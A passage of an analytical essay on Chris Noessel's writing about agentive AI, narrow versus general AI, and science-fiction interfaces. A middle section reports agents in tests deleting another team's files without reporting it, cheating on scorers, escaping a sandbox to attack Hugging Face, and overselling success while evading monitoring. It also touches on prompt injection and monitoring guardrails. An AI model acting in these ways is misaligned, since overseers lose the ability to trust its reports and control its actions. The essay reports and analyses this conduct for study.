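Companies might still resist this pull. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews Eric Drexler's argument that even superintelligence could take the form of many narrow systems, each with its own task. It also reviews pressures towards systems that act as agents and seek power. Drexler's model shows that narrow systems may be possible, but not that the market will favour them.

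In the *Frequently Asked Questions*, Noessel prepares for general AI to arrive, even though his claim about the two kinds of AI seems to imply that we should stop at narrow agents. He proposes giving general AI the world's agentive rules as a data set, to help it understand how people like to be treated.

With such rules, a household might tell Mr. McGregor to water the beds when the soil is dry, but never while the children are playing outside, and to ask before spending more than $40. Millions of these rules would record things people seldom write down, such as which decisions they want to make themselves, when they will tolerate an interruption and which mistakes they mind most. The exceptions might be the most informative, since people often add them after something has gone wrong.

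The data would also have serious gaps. Many of the settings would be manufacturers' defaults that nobody had changed. The rules would come only from people who own agents, and would cover what those people want for themselves. A general AI that learned from a landlord's rule to keep the heating at 16 degrees would learn about the landlord's bills but nothing about the tenants' comfort. People also write these rules for machines with very little power, such as sprinklers, so the rules don't help much in deciding when a far more capable system should overrule somebody.

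Understanding how people like to be treated is also different from treating them that way, since a con artist needs the same understanding. Whoever collected the rules would also hold the kind of detailed user models that Noessel warns about in chapter 12.

Developers have since trained language models on another kind of preference data. In Noessel's conversation with Martelaro and Saffer, Martelaro explained that people compare two of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer. This can teach the model to flatter them, because people like being flattered. He wondered whether designers should rate the outcome of the whole task instead. Agentive rules might be slightly easier to rate this way because their outcomes can be visible, as when a gardener checks whether the tomatoes are alive.

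### Delegated tasks on general-purpose models

The agents of 2026 do the kind of work Noessel described in 2017, but they mostly run on general-purpose language models, so a narrow task may be done by a general system. A Roomba that cleans a room badly leaves dust behind, while a general agent that cleans up a company's storage badly can delete another team's files, because it has the access and the ability.

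An agent did this in a test for the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

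The test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. There are 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of the models' training data. It had tested 20 models by early December, and some of the results were:

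| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Since all these models are general-purpose, breadth alone doesn't determine how often an agent cheats.

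The results also fit poorly with the second half of Noessel's claim, that general AI becomes more dangerous as it gets smarter. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and Google's newer Gemini 4 models, at 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their developers may have trained them harder against cheating, so the improvement isn't evidence that intelligence itself makes general AI safe. It does suggest that training matters as much as whether a system is narrow or general.

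According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stayed constant, since more capable models may cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect. AISI looked for cheating in its own evaluations, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. It used an automated monitor to read the models' reasoning and actions, and it treats the resulting counts as minimum estimates because the monitor could miss cases.

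Faisal describes a more extreme case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The traffic controller had also exploited its scoring, but it could only move simulated cars.

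Tests may exaggerate how often agents misbehave at work, so it helps to check records of real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which programmers used coding agents. The agents severely oversold their success in around 2 per cent of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it had failed to convert. At a rate of 2 per cent, a programmer who runs ten sessions a day could expect to meet each problem about once a week.

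A low cheating rate does not mean that a model resists misuse, either. Gray Swan's attackers also tried to get help with biological weapons, and a single attempt got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9 per cent of the time. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's but were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Prompt injection is the modern form of the gamed data that Noessel described in 2017. It is worse in that a web page that deceives a general agent may be able to redirect everything the agent does, rather than just distort search results.

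### Removing the agency instead of the breadth

Noessel's imaginary critic returns in the *Frequently Asked Questions* of his 2026 book, but Noessel no longer answers that narrow AI gets safer. Instead, he calls the book a "design antidote" to the misuse of his earlier ideas by companies that replace workers and concentrate wealth. This answer is better than his 2017 one because it addresses misuse, which his original argument left out.

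General AI now has its own chapter, "Assistants in an Era of General AI", which Noessel deliberately wrote with a large language model. An appendix lists his uses of such models throughout the book. The chapter's title implies that people will still want assistants once general AI exists, whereas in 2017 he thought general AI might make his designs for agents obsolete. He also argues in the book's *Frequently Asked Questions* that assistants mean nothing without someone to assist. That is a reason to prefer them for the sake of human dignity and employment, but it doesn't show that a general assistant is safe.

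In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more technical case for AI that explains the world without acting in it, which they called "Scientist AI". One part of the proposed system would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty so that the system didn't present guesses as facts. Bengio and his colleagues worry that current training methods, which teach models to imitate or please people, can produce agents that deceive their users or try to preserve themselves.

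Noessel therefore lets an AI act but limits its breadth, whereas Bengio's group proposes Scientist AI, which would have broad knowledge and no agency. Noessel's gardening service would turn on the water while its owner was at work, but it would cover only gardening. A Scientist AI could estimate how likely the beans were to die by Thursday and whether a blocked pipe was to blame, and it could also answer questions about medicine. Someone would still have to turn on the tap, so the owner could not forget about the garden.

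Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) offers a way to reconcile the two approaches. He argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that people can get most of the benefits from systems that lack at least one of them. A good narrow agent lacks generality and a Scientist AI lacks autonomy, while a general-purpose coding agent working unsupervised has a good deal of all three.

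The safety of both approaches still depends on how people use the system. Noessel's narrow agent can serve a bad owner, and somebody could ask a Scientist AI how to cause harm and then follow the answer. A programmer could also build an agent by connecting a Scientist AI to software that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then performs that action.

Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high. The guardrail would work much like the agents Noessel described in 2017, monitoring a stream of proposed actions and responding when a threshold was crossed, without anyone watching. But it would have to understand almost any action an agent might propose,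 so it could not be narrow.

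## How the book's ideas shaped Noessel's reading of science fiction

On his blog, Sci-fi interfaces, Noessel treats fictional devices as if they were real products and considers how well they serve their users. *Pregnancy Test*, for example, is a short review of a device in the television series *Black Mirror*. The test shows its result with a cartoon baby and the words "Lucky you!", which would be cruel to a woman who didn't want to be pregnant. The review recommends a neutral signal for real life but calls the baby perfect for the drama. Audiences rarely separate what works in a drama from what would work in real life. Actors follow a script in which the devices work, so a bad interface can look like a good one.

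Under the rules in the Sci-fi interfaces glossary, reviewers ignore what the film-makers intended and judge what is on the screen. This approach comes from New Criticism, a school of literary criticism. When a device looks absurd, reviewers first assume it is brilliant and try to work out why, which Noessel calls "apologetics". This may involve "backworlding", or adding a rule to the story's world so that the device makes sense.

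In the film *The Space Between Us*, Gardner, a boy on Mars, chats by text in real time with Tulsa, a girl on Earth, although a signal takes between 3 and 21 minutes each way. Noessel writes that his "recent dive into narrow AI" for the book may have suggested a new explanation, in which Tulsa is really chatting with a bot Gardner has trained. The bot starts a conversation when she comes online and sends him the transcript. If it doesn't know how he would answer a question, it stalls, perhaps by asking her to answer first, until his reply reaches Earth. He can also tell it to be less personal.

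The bot follows the book's pattern closely, with a setup, a trigger, a handoff and corrections. But Tulsa doesn't know she is talking to software. Noessel is uneasy about this and proposes an honest version in which both people know about the bot. The book's definition covers only the user, so an agent can meet it while misleading someone else.

Agents can also make apologetics too easy. In the *Star Wars Holiday Special*, a hidden communicator connects a family to Luke Skywalker without anyone dialling, ends the call by itself and rings loudly, even though the family is hiding it from the Empire. The blog's review suggests that an agent in the device recognises the family, overhears who they want to call and checks that it is safe to ring. A clever enough agent could explain almost any missing control, so readings like this are more useful as design exercises than as evidence about the films.

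### The Cloak of Levitation

In *Doctor Strange* (2016), the surgeon Stephen Strange becomes a sorcerer and acquires a cloak that can fly and act on its own. Noessel says in *The Cloak of Levitation* that he reviewed the cloak because of its connection with the book he had just published. When he first explains agency to people, he talks as if it were a quality of a product. That works for the Roomba, which has no handle and steers itself, but the Cloak helps Strange in several ways. Noessel therefore describes agency as a mode of relationship, which can change over time. In his example, a carpenter might leave most of her nails to a hammerbot but drive a delicate one herself.

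He lists the Cloak's functions in order of importance and sorts them by where Strange's attention is:

| Function | Example in the film | Strange's attention | Noessel's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying commands | Flies him to the Dark Dimension | On the command | A tool here, but could be any mode |
| Preventing harm | Blocks threats, pulls him clear or catches him | On defeating his enemy | Mostly agent |
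| Guiding his tactics | Drags him away from a halberd and towards a better weapon | On reaching the halberd | Agent, though it looks like an assistant |
| Keeping him presentable | Wipes blood off his face | Elsewhere, until he objects | Agent |

The Cloak acts purely on command only during the flight, and the other cases take more argument. Strange is paying attention to the fight while the Cloak protects him, but Noessel doesn't count this as assistance, because Strange is thinking about bringing down one particular enemy, not about combat in general, and the Cloak deals with threats he hasn't noticed. It would be assistance if Strange saw a rock coming and the Cloak added force to his dodge, but Noessel doesn't think the film shows this.

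Noessel's answer depends on how finely one describes the task. The same reasoning would make autocorrect an agent, because a writer is thinking about the sentence rather than the spelling. Yet Noessel classes it as closer to an assistant.

The halberd is harder still to classify. Strange reaches for it, but the Cloak knows it won't work and pulls him towards the Crimson Bands of Cyttorak, a magical restraint. Noessel calls this agentive because the Cloak is monitoring tactics that Strange isn't thinking about. But in the same post he says that assistants draw the user's attention and make suggestions, and that the Cloak has to draw Strange's attention to the Bands. It would be simpler to say the Cloak is an agent while it monitors the fight and becomes an assistant when it starts tugging at him. That also fits the idea of a changing relationship better than a single label does.

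The clearest case is the grooming, when the Cloak notices the blood and starts wiping it without an order. Strange tells it to stop, which Noessel counts as tuning in the book's sense.

Noessel thinks a sophisticated product should change modes when its user wants it to. The Cloak often changes modes on its own judgement, and it overrules Strange about the halberd. It was right, but it would have pulled just as hard if it had been wrong, and it couldn't have explained itself because it can't speak. Noessel would give it language, perhaps as words that form in the weave. Strange loses time in fights interpreting its gestures, and he would struggle to judge its intentions if it did something ethically questionable.

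Noessel then uses apologetics to defend the Cloak's silence. A talking Cloak that knew more than Strange would upstage the hero, and conversation would encourage him to use it as an assistant. The first reason is about storytelling, but the second applies to real products, because a user who is talking to an agent is no longer leaving it to do the job.

### JARVIS and the display that keeps Tony Stark busy

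Noessel suspects that JARVIS, the talking AI in Tony Stark's Iron Man suit, misleads its user. In *So…videoconferencing* and the post before it, he argues that JARVIS does nearly all the flying and fighting while Stark acts as an "onboard manager". Stark could not aim the weapons in his palms while dodging through the air, or hold his arms in position for a five-hour flight to the Middle East. When he fires small missiles at several hostage-takers at once, he seems only to indicate the targets.

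Noessel also counted at least 29 elements in the helmet display during Stark's first flight. About 87 per cent of them moved without Stark asking, and six disappeared in under two seconds. Noessel concludes that the display is a placebo, meant to make Stark feel in control and keep him occupied. Stark can still give orders that JARVIS must follow, but he bases them on what JARVIS chooses to show him.

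A simpler explanation for the clutter is that it looks exciting on a cinema screen, but Noessel's method excludes this from the start. The theory is more useful as a warning to designers. The book relies on displays and alerts to keep users in charge, and a user may not be able to tell an informative display from a merely reassuring one. Noessel thinks real people may want the reassurance, because they like to feel involved even when the technology does the work better alone.

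These posts probably date from about 2015, judging by a screenshot's file name, and the series already uses the word "agentive". Noessel therefore tried out the idea on films before he published the book and applied it to them afterwards.

The book uses science fiction sparingly. Noessel says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that chapter 13 contrasts science fiction written with agentive concepts and without them. He doesn't name the two stories there, and Clark doesn't name them in notes on the chapter. Noessel sends readers to the blog's "agentive" tag for more examples, so he clearly regards the book and the reviews as related.

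### Untold AI

In 2018 Noessel began studying the messages of whole stories rather than single devices. In *Untold AI video*, Noessel (2020) said that people's views of AI depend largely on how they know it, and that most know it through science fiction. He wanted to find out which useful stories were missing.

The study grew out of a workshop Noessel ran in Norway in 2017. He listed about 120 films, series and episodes, going back to *Metropolis* (1927), and considered what each implied people should do about AI now. As he explains on Sci-fi interfaces, this produced 35 "takeaways", the most common being that AI will be a useful servant. He then condensed recommendations from AI researchers and institutes into one list and compared it with the takeaways. He found 22 of the recommendations in the stories and 27 missing.

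These totals are inexact. Noessel splits public policy between the two lists because the stories dealt with autonomous weapons and privacy but not with legal liability. He also counts the need for better design tools as missing, although he had earlier decided that its absence didn't matter. A poster he published soon afterwards raised the number missing to 29. By then he had added Google's AI principles and the Juvet Agenda, which he had helped write and had first left out to stay objective.

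Noessel ties Untold AI to the book less openly than he ties the Cloak to it, so most of the connections between them have to be inferred. The most obvious is the division into narrow, general and super AI. On Sci-fi interfaces, he argues that each needs a different public message. Narrow AI, which he expects to get safer, is already useful and disruptive. General AI might lead to a willing workforce, a revolt or a new kind of citizen. Super AI is the riskiest, but with the right goals it could help with problems such as climate change and disease. In chapter 12 of the book, Noessel likewise considers agentive technology separately from general and super AI.

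The distinction is largely absent from the results, however, because most of the takeaways refer simply to "AI". A film about a superintelligence and one about a weapon with narrow AI can both support the takeaway that evil people will use AI for evil.

Noessel also excludes what he calls "mundane" technology from the study, such as the doors in *Star Trek*, which detect whether someone means to walk through them before they open. He leaves such technology out because its benefits are small and its risks close to nil, but he would include an everyday system if it did valuable work or carried a hidden social risk. The exclusion makes sense for a study of warnings, but it removes the fictional counterparts of the thermostats and pet feeders that appear throughout the book. Untold AI therefore can't show whether films neglect the kind of agent Noessel most wants people to understand.

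Several of the missing recommendations resemble the book's advice on staying in charge of an agent:

- **Monitoring.** Researchers wanted new measures that would show when AI was becoming dangerous. According to Clark's notes, the book's chapter on evaluation tells designers to check whether an agent acts when it should, and to compare results with and without it.
- **Stated confidence.** An AI that recommends a doctorate should reveal if it is only 16 per cent sure. The book wants agents to make suggestions only when their confidence is high.
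- **Explanation.** Researchers wanted AI to give understandable reasons, especially in court cases and after failures. The book's alerts give the user the problem and the threshold, which is a much smaller demand.
- **Human review.** Anyone affected by an AI's decision should be able to object and have a person look at it.

The resemblance is weakest for human review. In the book, users can correct their own agents. But a defendant judged by an AI is not its user and cannot change its settings, so the defendant, like Tulsa, has to accept what somebody else's software does.

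Noessel blames the gaps partly on the demands of drama. A writer who includes a monitoring system must explain both the AI and what is watching it, which slows the story down. He also thinks audiences know too little about AI to reject silly plots, so producers keep paying for them. But he admits he has "no idea" why monitoring in particular is so rare, since police and courtroom dramas could easily include it.

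### How far to trust the count

Noessel did nearly all the coding himself. He calls it "much more of a craft than a science", describes his site as a hobbyist blog and invites readers to correct his public spreadsheet. He also calls the study a Fermi problem, meaning a rough estimate. That is a fair defence of his rankings, where small mistakes may cancel out, but it works less well for a list of missing stories, because overlooking a single scene can wrongly put an item on the list.

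Such scenes are not hard to find. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL predicts that a part will fail, the astronauts test it and find nothing wrong, and a twin computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. Another coder might count the astronauts' test as human review. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, which Noessel's list doesn't name, the robot C-3PO quotes the odds against surviving an asteroid field, which comes close to stating confidence.

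Noessel also coded each story as a whole, so *Avengers: Age of Ultron* is one entry even though it contains several AIs, good and bad. He argues that audiences learn from the contrast between them. This approach is reasonable, but it loses a lot of detail. In his review of the Cloak, by comparison, he found several kinds of relationship in a single garment.

Noessel admits that franchises get extra weight. The *Terminator* and *Transformers* films have five entries each, while all of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* counts as one. This distorts his ranking of the most common messages but hardly affects the main count, because a recommendation counts as told if it appears in even one story. Giving an obscure film as much weight as a blockbuster is a more serious problem for that count, since he did the study because of science fiction's influence on the public.

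In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in AI and related fields about which AI stories dominated and which were missing. The academics thought that most stories presented AI either as a threat or as a solution to everything. They wanted more stories about narrow AI and ordinary life, and one of them predicted that "a lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories." Their suggestions included gardening, heating and watering the lawn, which are very close to the book's own examples.

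These experts wanted the sort of material that Noessel had excluded as mundane. In explaining its absence, he emphasises drama and public understanding, while Chubb and colleagues ask who tells the stories and who profits from them. They argue that technology companies and the media gain attention and money from extreme stories. If so, better-informed audiences might not be enough to change what gets made.

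The interviews can't confirm Noessel's count, because Chubb and colleagues studied experts' opinions and did not check them against stories. Some of those opinions are also out of date. In 2020, one scientist they interviewed dismissed fears about AI on the grounds that these systems were inflexible and could do only narrowly defined tasks. Stories limited to narrow AI would now leave out the general-purpose models behind most new agents, even those with jobs as dull as watering a lawn.
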